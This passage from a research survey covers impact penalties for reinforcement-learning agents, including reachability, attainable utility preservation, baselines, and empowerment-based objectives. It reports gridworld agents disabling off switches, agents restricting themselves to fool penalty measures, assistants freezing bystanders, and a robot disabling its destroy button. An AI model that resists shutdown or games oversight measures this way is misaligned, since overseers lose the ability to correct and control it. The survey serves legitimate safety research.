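The cancellation is the same one that makes *potential-based reward shaping* work. Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, and badly chosen extras can teach it the wrong task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a way to add them safely. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the resulting total:

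new total = old total + γᵀ · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't influence the first state, and in an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term for the final state shrinks to zero. The extra rewards therefore don't change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent may earn positive shaping rewards on individual steps around a loop, but can't raise its total by repeating the loop.

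A designer could build an option penalty this way by setting Φ to −βm. In an endless task, the penalty would then have no effect. It would give the robot no reason to break the vase, but no reason to leave the bucket outside either.

In a task that ends after T steps, the robot is still penalized βγᵀm for the options it holds in the final state, so it has a reason to get rid of them before then. If breaking the vase loses it 1 point at any step, it does best to wait until its last move, when discounting makes that loss smallest. With γ at 0.95, breaking the vase on that move leaves the robot better off at any weight above about 1.05. Under a level penalty, by contrast, the robot does best to break the vase immediately.

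*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) discusses this leftover term and the usual remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. For an option penalty, that means reversing the penalty at the end for any options the robot still holds. This removes the incentive to break the vase, along with every other effect of the penalty on the best policy. To deter the robot from gaining options without rewarding it for destroying them, a designer can't score a loss as simply the negative of a gain.

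### When one option stands in for another

Even an absolute-change penalty can miss a destroyed option if it adds everything into one total before comparing. Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection to a penalty on reductions in empowerment. In their example, a dish of sushi is on a conveyor belt. If the agent replaced the sushi with a vase, which would break at the end of the belt, it might lose access to some states and gain access to equally many others. Its empowerment could stay the same, so it would receive no penalty for destroying the vase.

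The robot with the bucket has a stronger reason to exploit such a total. In this example, the room is either dry or flooded, distance doesn't matter, and nobody can dry the electronics out. The baseline is the starting state, in which the robot has no water.

| Situation | Can the robot have a dry room? | Can it have a flooded room? | Change in the total | Changes added one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
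| No water in the room | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Full bucket in the room | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Water spilled | No | Yes | 0 | 2 |

A robot charged at every step for the change in the total number of outcomes it can reach can end the charge by flooding the electronics. The flooded room replaces the dry one as the only reachable outcome, so the count returns to 1. If the designer compares each outcome separately, flooding the room doubles the charge, because losing the dry room counts as well as gaining the flooded one. Relative reachability and AUP both compare outcomes separately. In Krakovna and colleagues' example with two vases, the robot has broken only the first vase, while in the baseline only the second is broken. The robot can reach as many states as the baseline, but relative reachability still gives a penalty of 1/4.

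Separate comparisons still miss any outcome that the designer's list leaves out.

### What to compare the present with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes the world. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant, though, a customer at the end of the conveyor belt is about to eat the dish. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can never again reach a state with that dish in it, so it receives a penalty even though it did nothing. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, which means stopping other people or natural processes from changing things.

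The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that such baselines are reference points for measuring an agent's impact, not standards for judging its performance. The baseline can therefore be a world in which something bad happens.

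An absolute-change penalty causes trouble in a second example, in which a vase is moving toward the end of a belt, where it will fall and break. The agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the world differs from the baseline at every later step, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty. After collecting the reward, it can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

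Offsetting brings back the original vase problem. The rescued vase gives the agent options that the baseline lacks, so the agent is penalized at every step until it destroys the vase. A losses-only penalty can cause the same behavior if it takes into account how long each state takes to reach, because the state with a broken vase takes longer to reach once the vase is off the belt. If the penalty ignores that distance, the agent loses nothing by rescuing the vase and has nothing to offset.

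Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to avoid this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with doing nothing for just that step. Once it has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so keeping it safe adds no penalty, while putting it back would be a new change.

A stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once. With the earlier weight of 0.1 and γ at 0.95, a robot that breaks a vase under a losses-only penalty receives a total penalty of about 1.9 points with a starting-state baseline, but only 0.1 with a stepwise one. A designer who switches from the starting-state baseline to the stepwise one therefore needs a much larger weight to protect the same vase.

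A comparison one step ahead can also miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a whole vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, nothing seems lost at first because the robot can still take it back. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the robot did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. They average the scores along each rollout, giving later steps less weight. With γ at 0.95, the reachability of a whole vase averages 1 if the robot leaves it on the shelf and about 0.10 if the robot puts it on the belt, so the robot is penalized for nearly the whole loss when it puts the vase there.

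Once the agent has been penalized for predicted damage, though, it has no reason to prevent that damage. Suppose a robot opens a freezer to fetch something and is penalized because the rollout predicts spoiled food. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the freezer open and the food would spoil. Closing the door would change that outcome, so under an absolute-change penalty the robot would be penalized again. With the ordinary inaction baseline, it would have a reason to close the freezer, so offsetting is sometimes what the owner wants.

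Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to define a suitable baseline for every task.

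### Two sets of gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested these designs in several small gridworlds, using a tabular Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error and keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. They combined the baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, in losses-only and absolute-change versions where that distinction applied. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes in each gridworld, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A hidden score measured whether the agent had done what the designer wanted.

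| Task | Unsafe behavior | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | All pass | All absolute-change versions fail, as do discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability | All pass |
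| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |
| Off switch | Disables the switch | All pass | Losses-only relative reachability and attainable utility fail | Not tested |

In the Vase task, losses-only attainable utility with the inaction baseline avoided offsetting only some of the time, probably because learning hadn't converged. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passed the Sushi task only because the agent could never return to the starting state, whatever it did. It therefore always received the maximum penalty and had nothing to gain by interfering.

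For each penalty and task, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. If a design failed, none of the eight weights worked, which is fairly strong evidence against it. A pass shows only that at least one weight worked, and a designer outside a test environment would have no hidden score to help find it.

Turner and colleagues tested five tasks. In Options, the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, and in Damage, it should avoid bumping into a person. In Correction, it should let people switch it off, and in Interference, it should let a pallet reach the person waiting for it. In these four tasks, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal. In Offset, the task with the vase on the belt, it earned its reward by rescuing the vase. A hidden score subtracted 2 points for the side effect in each task.

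Each auxiliary reward function assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. AUP normally used 30 of these functions, although five were enough in the Options task. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. The exceptions were the standard agent, which had no penalty, and model-free AUP, which learned by trial and error.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
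|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (absolute change, stepwise inaction) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (losses only, inaction) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
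| Standard agent, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The standard agent passed Offset and Interference, so the penalties meant to make the agent safer caused the failures in those two columns. Relative reachability's two failures in the table did not necessarily come from measuring reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tasks if it used absolute change and the stepwise baseline.

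In both studies, agents given a losses-only penalty with an inaction or stepwise inaction baseline disabled the off switch, except under the unreachability penalty in Krakovna and colleagues' test. Agents penalized for absolute change from either baseline left the switch alone if they could look far enough ahead. Model-free AUP could not look that far ahead, because it compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. In Turner and colleagues' example of this problem, the penalty is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their γ of 0.996.

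The two studies got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues had picked the best of eight weights for each penalty, which may explain the difference. They noted that even the losses-only result didn't carry over to another gridworld, where an interrupted agent got stuck instead of having its episode end.

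To pass Correction, the agent also had to leave its task unfinished, because it could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. That was the right outcome in this test, but Krakovna and colleagues warned that penalizing absolute change, which counts gains as well as losses, can discourage improvements more than penalizing only losses does. For example, a robot asked to free a jammed door would be penalized for making the rooms behind it accessible.

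These results come from toy environments and date from 2018 to 2020. Krakovna and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and did not claim to have found every bad incentive. Their method computed reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible in a gridworld but not in a factory. AUP needs only one set of Q values for each auxiliary reward function, but its most successful version relied on a perfect model.

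### Tests of signed penalties, and work since 2020

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent under a plain level penalty on its own options. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) comes closest, with a small additional test that removed the absolute value from AUP, leaving a signed penalty. In the Options and Damage rooms, the agent behaved exactly as it did under ordinary AUP.

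The match is surprising because an agent with no penalty shoves the crate into the corner. The shove ought to lower the agent's average attainable utility, so a signed penalty should give it extra reward for shoving. That extra reward can't have been negligible if a penalty of the same size was enough to make ordinary AUP take another route. The paper reports the match without explaining it. The result is weak evidence against the prediction that signed penalties lead to destruction, since it comes from one test in two small rooms. Someone could investigate by recording how much the signed penalty changed the agent's reward for each move.

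The same paper studies an agent that must act before people tell it the correct reward function. Such an agent should balance the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue many possible reward functions later. In the general formula, this is a signed penalty with the opposite sign, which penalizes losses and rewards gains. The paper doesn't derive AUP from this result, and it calls the choice of baseline and f "more of an art than a science."

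*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained agents with a penalty at every step for a different kind of power, the power a teammate had over the agent. It measured this power by how much reward the agent would lose if the teammate turned against it. An agent could lower the penalty by depending less on its teammate.

Absolute change has been more widely adopted. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses it in one of the five parts of an agent's objective. In order of priority, the agent should defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large impacts and do its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a higher-priority part. The fourth part is AUP adapted to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. It averages the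 absolute changes in the agent's expectations of several auxiliary scores.

This objective has a separate term for the off switch, so protecting the switch doesn't depend on which auxiliary scores the designer chooses. That term also uses absolute change, so it penalizes the agent for any difference it makes to the predicted chance that the switch will work. Nayebi proves that an agent that maximizes this objective in a one-round game waits for approval and leaves the switch alone. For longer games, he bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned the objective's five parts imperfectly. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it leaves open how to measure impact for agents that use tools over many hours.

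Nayebi's baseline is an imaginary action that leaves the world unchanged. That suits a one-round game in which only the agent and a person can change anything. But in a restaurant with a moving belt, comparing the future with an unchanged present would again give the agent a reason to take the sushi.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies AUP's absolute differences to language-model agents, but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers. The penalty therefore no longer has to measure options. In text-based adventure games, it reduced ethical violations while largely preserving the agent's reward. Those games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations.

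According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on side effects in language-model agents has instead mostly examined them during evaluation. In one such evaluation, ToolEmu, a second language model imitates the agent's tools, so evaluators can see the agent issue a risky command without losing any real files.

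## When the agent removes its own abilities instead

A robot needs a working arm to break a vase, so it can remove the option by disabling its arm instead of smashing the vase. Suppose the room holds three vases and a level penalty counts each one the robot could break, with the penalty weight at 0.1, γ at 0.95 and 1 point lost per smashed vase, as before. The robot gains about 2.6 points by smashing all three, one per step. Disabling its arm removes all three options at once and avoids 5.7 points of penalty, so the robot prefers to disable it if it would lose less than about 3.1 points by doing so. It would probably keep the arm while it still had boxes to carry, but it might disable it after delivering the last one, which would leave the vases intact.

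### Lowering a penalty by restricting oneself

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, stated the general problem. If a penalty depends on what an agent could do in the future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions, even if its effect on the world stays the same. The agent could restrict itself physically or through its programming, or it could close off some future possibilities.

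Armstrong's simplest example takes place in a gridworld with two buttons. The robot earns 1 point the first time it steps on the blue button. The red button serves only to define the penalty, which depends on how quickly the robot could reach it. From d steps away, the robot's attainable utility for pressing the red button is γᵈ. The robot starts eight steps away, and in the gains-only version it incurs a penalty whenever it could reach the button sooner than that:

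penalty = β · max(γᵈ − γ⁸, 0)

With γ at 0.95, the starting value γ⁸ is 0.66. A short corridor leads to the blue button in about nine turns, but it runs beside the red button, where the value rises to 0.95. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and never brings the robot closer to the red button than it was at the start. If β is high, the robot takes the winding corridor, and its discounted reward is 0.24 instead of 0.63.

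Suppose the robot can make itself unable to turn while walking. It can still go straight down the short corridor, but it can't turn toward the red button, so its attainable utility for pressing that button never rises and it incurs no penalty. The robot never planned to press the red button, so disabling its turning changes only what it could have done on the way.

If the state includes whether the robot can turn, the removal condition from earlier applies to the robot's steering as it did to the vase. The robot loses nothing by giving up a turn it didn't intend to make, much as the diner who expected to order the salad lost nothing by avoiding the burger.

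How much this matters depends on why the designer wanted the robot to stay away from the red button. If the only worry was that the robot might press it, a robot that can't turn is safer than one that can. But Armstrong also suggests imagining that any robot that spends too long near the button has a small chance of escaping its confinement. In that case, the robot that can't turn walks straight into the danger. The penalty was meant to limit its power to press the button, but now it limits only the pressing itself and gives the robot no reason to take the other corridor.

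### Limits on gains and limits on losses

A losses-only penalty, by contrast, rises by 0.66β if the robot can never turn again, because its attainable utility for pressing the red button falls from 0.66 to 0. Armstrong found more generally that an agent can weaken a limit on gaining ability by restricting itself, but not a limit on losing ability.

Naiff and Goel (2023) review research on such penalties in *Low-impact agency* and explain that reachability and attainable utility are both *indexical* measures, meaning that they depend on what this particular agent can bring about. These measures can therefore change when only the agent has changed. A penalty on the state of the world itself, such as the number of broken vases, isn't indexical, so the agent can't reduce it just by giving up an ability.

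Armstrong concluded that the problem undermines attainable utility preservation (AUP) more than relative reachability, because only AUP is meant to keep the agent from gaining power. AUP also penalizes losses of ability, so the robot can't avoid the penalty just by giving up its ability to turn. But Armstrong expected that a capable agent could find restrictions that kept its measured ability near the baseline while it did things the designer wanted to prevent.

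The protection against losses also depends on the baseline. It holds with the ordinary inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives the 0.66β penalty only once, when it gives up turning, and receives none at any later step on which it does nothing, whatever is happening around it. Armstrong found that limits on losses could fail with the stepwise baseline too.

Even with the ordinary inaction baseline, a penalty that counts only losses leaves the agent free to gain power. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent could make large changes to the world and still be able to achieve as many goals as before. For example, if distance doesn't matter, relative reachability wouldn't penalize a robot with the tools to remake any vase for smashing every vase in the building, because the robot could still remake them all, although it might never do so.

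### Turner's penalty on gains toward the agent's own goal

Alex Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, proposed a different measure in 2020. Turner recognized that under AUP, a very capable agent might become much better at pursuing its own goal while its scores on the auxiliary reward functions stayed the same. But an agent that maximizes a reward function R would seek power in order to earn more of R, so Turner suggested measuring its attainable utility for R itself. The penalty would then be

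λ · max(E[V_R(sₐ)] − E[V_R(s_∅)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

Here s is the current state, sₐ is the next state if the agent takes action a, and s_∅ is the next state if it does nothing. V_R is attainable utility for R. The numerator is the gain in V_R from acting instead of waiting, excluding any reward the agent collects on the current step. The denominator is how much of R the agent would lose by waiting one step and then acting as well as possible. If the agent would lose nothing by waiting, it waits.

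Model-free AUP's penalty was too small in the off-switch case because it compared an action with a one-step wait. Dividing by the loss from waiting keeps the penalty from shrinking in this way.

Turner stopped penalizing losses in the agent's ability to earn R for two reasons. First, the agent is already trying to earn R, so it has a reason not to waste that ability. Second, a cautious agent will often do things that leave it less able to earn R than the best possible plan would, and Turner didn't want to penalize it for that. For example, an agent that collects a one-time reward has less left to earn.

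Turner ran a quick check of the new penalty in Correction, the gridworld with the off switch. The model-free AUP agent had resisted shutdown at any penalty weight λ up to 1. With the new penalty, the agent resisted only when λ was 0.125 or less.

This is weak evidence that the penalty identifies resistance to shutdown, because the agent in Correction passes by leaving its task unfinished. Turner attributed the penalty to the agent following the best policy for R on its way to the goal. An agent that was only discouraged from working would also have left the switch alone.

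The ten-step box delivery shows how that could happen. Suppose the robot earns 1 point on the tenth step and γ is 0.95. Each of the first nine steps leaves it closer to the reward than waiting would, so the formula penalizes each one by about 1.05λ. The tenth step collects the reward without adding to the robot's ability to earn more, so it incurs no penalty. With discounting, the nine penalties outweigh the reward if λ is above about 0.08, and the robot stays where it is. If λ is lower, the robot takes the same route as it would with no penalty.

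Victoria Krakovna, who led the relative reachability paper, worried about this pattern. She expected an agent with Turner's penalty to either do nothing or just maximize its task reward, depending on λ. She wanted tests in which a useful agent could do something in between.

Rohin Shah, who coauthored *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* with Turner, questioned whether the underlying idea made sense, since pursuing a goal over time usually involves becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that this instruction was clear only because it named what the manager mustn't do. Even then, he wasn't sure whether it ruled out repairing a broken machine or switching to steel that produced fewer defects. Turner thought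 these were good questions but still believed the idea had some merit.

Using the agent's own goal doesn't remove Armstrong's objection either. V_R still depends on what the agent could do if it set out to maximize R, so the agent could change V_R by restricting its future actions. Turner's partial defense was that the agent's actual objective is R minus a penalty, so it can never get more than V_R. If it held V_R down to avoid penalties, it would also limit the reward it could get. Armstrong answered that the basic problem remained as long as the agent could add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions. Turner wrote, "I basically agree," and wondered whether some other design could avoid giving the agent that incentive.

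Krakovna also objected that this version can't prevent side effects, even in principle. If the robot's task is to carry boxes and it can do so just as well after breaking a vase, breaking the vase doesn't increase its ability to earn R. The penalty is zero, so the robot again has no reason to walk around the vase. If the penalty used random auxiliary reward functions instead, some would probably depend on the vase. Krakovna pointed out that the agent's own reward function usually omits much of what people care about, and that designers wouldn't need an impact penalty if it didn't.

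Her larger example was an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory. The system would incur a penalty for reading a biology textbook, because that would make it better at its task. If a virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, the system would incur no penalty unless the pandemic happened to improve its ability to design viruses.

Turner agreed that the new version would do badly in tests of ordinary side effects. It was meant for superhuman systems, which he expected to do most of their damage by taking power from people. Krakovna was less sure, because a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war could be catastrophic without anyone taking over.

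Turner later became less hopeful about using impact penalties on very advanced AI. In an interview with Filan (2021), he said he was inclined to think there was no clean way to stop a utility-maximizing agent from seeking power. He still saw some chance that a suitable measure of the agent's ability to pursue its main goal would work. But he expected that even with a good penalty, competing companies would keep allowing their systems a little more impact until they allowed too much.

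### When a designer would want an ability gone

An agent that gives up an ability may be doing what its designer hoped. *The shutdown problem* lists ways that future AI agents might avoid being turned off, including disabling their off switches, copying themselves to new servers and blocking people's access to their power source. Few designers would mind if a penalty led an agent to give up those abilities permanently.

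This makes people safer only if the agent actually loses the ability, rather than just appearing to lose it on the designer's measure. Armstrong compares an agent that satisfies limits on both gains and losses to someone who carries very little cash but keeps a bank card. To a designer who measured only cash, this person would seem unable to buy much. Similarly, a robot may lose one way of reaching a result but keep another that the measure leaves out, or it may be able to recover the ability later. The designer would have to test what the robot can still bring about, using something other than the score that the robot has a reason to lower.

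The ability also mustn't pass to another person or system. An agent that can't disable its own off switch isn't much safer if another system can disable the switch instead. Naiff and Goel note that if another system acts independently, or the agent persuades a person to act for it, the agent's measured ability is not a reliable guide to what might happen. Turner told Filan that being able to turn an agent off might have to include being able to turn off any other agents it had created.

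Designers could try to measure the abilities of everything the agent sets in motion, but they would first have to decide what has abilities. Armstrong imagines a boulder rolling past the red button. Its momentum keeps it from changing course, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if it decided to turn. A simple machine built only to go straight can't turn either. Designers would need a rule for when to treat such a machine as an agent with options rather than as a boulder.

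Even if the ability is really gone and nothing else has taken it over, the agent may have given up something useful. The robot that can't turn won't press the red button, but it also can't steer around a person who steps into the corridor. A robot that disables its arm to avoid breaking a vase can't catch one that is falling. A penalty on total ability counts the dangerous and helpful uses of an arm alike, so a designer who wants the helpful ones has to give the robot some other reason to keep the arm.

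## Whose options disappear when an object is destroyed

A robot that disables its own arm gives up its options, and people lose only the help it would have given them. A robot that breaks a vase also takes options from the owner, who could have displayed it, put flowers in it or sold it. A level penalty on the robot's options does not count the owner's loss.

Suppose a workshop contains a vase, a drill that twelve people share, and the key to a locker that only the robot uses. The robot needs none of them for its task. Each object adds 1 to the robot's option measure, because it could break the vase, drill a hole or open the locker. As before, the penalty weight β is 0.1, γ is 0.95, there is no end date, and the robot loses 1 point for each object it destroys.

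| Object destroyed | Penalty the robot avoids | Robot's net gain | Options other people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3, all of them the owner's |
| Shared drill | 1.9 | 0.9 | 12, one for each person |
| Key to the robot's locker | 1.9 | 0.9 | None |

The robot destroys all three objects. It has no reason to start with the key, although the key is the only one nobody else would miss. If the drill were slightly easier to destroy, the robot would destroy it first.

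A penalty on absolute change would stop the robot from destroying any of them, but it would protect the locker key as strongly as the drill. It could also miss a loss that falls only on other people. If the robot locks the drill in a cabinet that only it can open, its own options hardly change because it can still use the drill, but twelve people can no longer use it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes reachability measures because an assistant can take away a person's influence over their surroundings while every state stays reachable.

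*Be Considerate* (2021) quotes a remark that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on others. It proposes that an agent should consider the future welfare and agency of others directly, instead of only its own future abilities. In the workshop, a designer could try this by changing the robot's reward to

r − β · m(s) + α · M(s)

where M(s) counts other people's options and α is the weight on them. If destroying an object lowers m by Δ and M by K, it now pays the robot when

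(βΔ − αK) · γ/(1 − γ) > c + L

where c and L are, as before, the immediate cost of removal and the value of the robot's own later use. With α at 0.1, the robot would lose 4.8 points by breaking the vase and 21.9 by wrecking the drill. It still gains 0.9 by throwing away its locker key, which harms nobody. If α is below about 0.016, the robot breaks the vase as before.

### A penalty on another player's options

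If α is negative, the robot has a reason to take options away from people. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built such an objective on purpose, to create enemies for video games. Their test game took place on a grid, where a player tried to reach a goal square and a computer-controlled character took turns with the player. At each turn, the character chose the action with the highest expected value of

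0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment measures how much the character's actions can influence what the player perceives, and it kept the character close enough to interfere. The character looked three steps ahead. The formula has no term for attacking, but an injury lowered empowerment right away because the researchers made a wounded character's actions more likely to fail.

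The second term penalizes the level of someone else's options. On a platform surrounded by lava, a character that could only move walked up to the player and blocked their way. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and stopped them from climbing back until they died. Death removes all the player's options, so this objective rewards killing the player, just as a penalty on unused options rewards breaking the vase.

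Then the researchers gave the character the ability to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it healed them just enough to keep them alive but too weak to escape. A living player gave the character something to control, which raised its own empowerment. When the researchers lowered the weight on that term, the character let the player die.

In another setup, a wall separated the player from the character, which stood beside triggers for turrets that could shoot the player. The character stepped on the triggers whose turrets would hit the player on the way to the goal.

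Guckelsberger and colleagues chose a few scenarios to show a range of behavior, and they controlled the player themselves. The character also assumed that the player moved at random. The results therefore show what a penalty on another's options can lead to, but not how often. The character found these tactics by searching ahead, so no one had to program them and it didn't have to discover them by chance during training.

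### Helping one person at another's expense

A designer who wants a helpful assistant would turn the penalty into a reward for increasing a person's options. But an assistant that serves one person may still take options from others. Yang and colleagues tested this in gridworlds of 25 squares with three agents: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned 1 point for reaching a goal, which then moved to another square. Only the assistant could move the boxes that blocked their paths.

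The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. They estimated a person's empowerment by how much the person's next move affected that person's position three steps later if everyone otherwise moved at random. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment over an episode than with an assistant that acted at random.

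The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

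The assistants did this in several ways. One that couldn't pull boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to make a narrow gap and stayed in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant maximizing the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them.

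Among assistants that maximized empowerment, those that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that could only move a box they were standing next to. The researchers think the more capable assistants had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

These percentages count any fall in empowerment, however small, so they don't show how much bystanders lost. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to reach that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so leaving it counted as disempowerment. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with an assistant that did nothing, since that assistant would also have left the box in place.

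The researchers also tried a joint objective that added the two people's empowerment with equal weights. They tested it in 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could score at their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the other 48 percent. Overall, under the joint objective, the user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more than with an assistant that served only the user.

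The joint objective helped bystanders partly at the user's expense, though in one layout that the paper shows in detail, the user and the bystander both did better than with a random assistant. Somebody has to choose the weights, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favor. The assistant must also know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd. None of the assistants could destroy a box, so the experiment shows whose options an assistant gives up but doesn't show whether it would break things to help someone.

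### Adding up everyone's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that covers any number of people. The robot has no task reward and isn't penalized for its own options, so it has no reason to break a vase just to lose the option of breaking it.

Their measure starts with a list of goals that a person might have, each of them an event the person could want. The robot doesn't try to guess which goal the person actually has. For each goal g, it estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain it if they tried, using a model of human behavior that includes mistakes. It then computes

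X = Σ V(g)²

and the person's power is log₂ X, in bits. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. If each choice led instead to a coin toss between two outcomes, there would be four outcomes, each attainable half the time, and X would be only 1.

To combine people, the robot's reward at each step is

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η

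where η is slightly above 1, which discourages the robot from making everyone powerless now in return for more power later. Because the formula uses reciprocals, losing an option counts for more when a person has few of them. The robot favors actions that lead to higher long-term totals of U, but it doesn't always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham hope that this limits the damage if the measure leaves out something important.

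Suppose a heavy vase blocks a doorway that twelve people want to use, and the robot can clear the doorway only by smashing the vase. The owner would lose three options, and each of the twelve would gain one. If the robot added up everyone's options, it would smash the vase for a net gain of nine options.

Heitzig and Potham's formula also depends on how many options each person already has. If all thirteen people start with ten goals they are sure to attain, smashing the vase lowers the sum of reciprocals from 1.30 to 1.23, so the robot smashes it. If the owner starts with only four, smashing the vase raises the sum from 1.45 to 2.09, so the robot leaves it alone. The formula protects people with few options, but it still lets the robot destroy an object when enough other people benefit.

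The same limit applies to a person's last choice. If two people have two options each and one of them loses an option, the reciprocal of that person's number of options rises from 1/2 to 1. The other person's reciprocal will fall by less than 1/2 however many options they gain, so their gain can't make up for the loss. With three people who start with two options each, however, the robot could leave one with a single option and give the other two five each. The sum of the reciprocals would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, so the robot would prefer this.

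Under the general rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), if the formula uses 1/X^ξ instead of 1/X, the robot can't justify taking someone's last choice to benefit at most 2^ξ − 1 other people with two options each. To rule out the trade when a million people would gain, ξ would have to be about 20. But at that value, the robot wouldn't take one of a person's ten options even to give unlimited options to seven others who also had ten. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme.

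### Options the robot would still take away

Even with only one person, this measure can give the robot a reason to remove some of that person's options, partly because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person who picks the option they want 95 percent of the time from a menu of two would do so 53 percent of the time from a menu of 19 and 17 percent from a menu of 100. This person has 2.4 bits of power with a menu of 19 but only 1.5 with a menu of 100. A robot that could set the length of the menu would therefore choose about 19 options, and would have a reason to shorten a menu of 100.

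The robot also has a reason to withhold options that could eliminate a person's future options. In another example, it can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma if they took it. Suppose the person can attain 100 goals while awake and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. The robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million.

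The person may also want to be able to destroy the robot. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. With the robot's help, the person can attain 100 goals. If the robot expects the person to press each working button 1 percent of the time, it always disables the destroy button. It keeps the pause button working unless the person could attain only about one goal without help. If the chance of pressing the destroy button is 0.1 percent, the robot leaves both buttons working, but only if the person could attain at least about 92 goals without its help.

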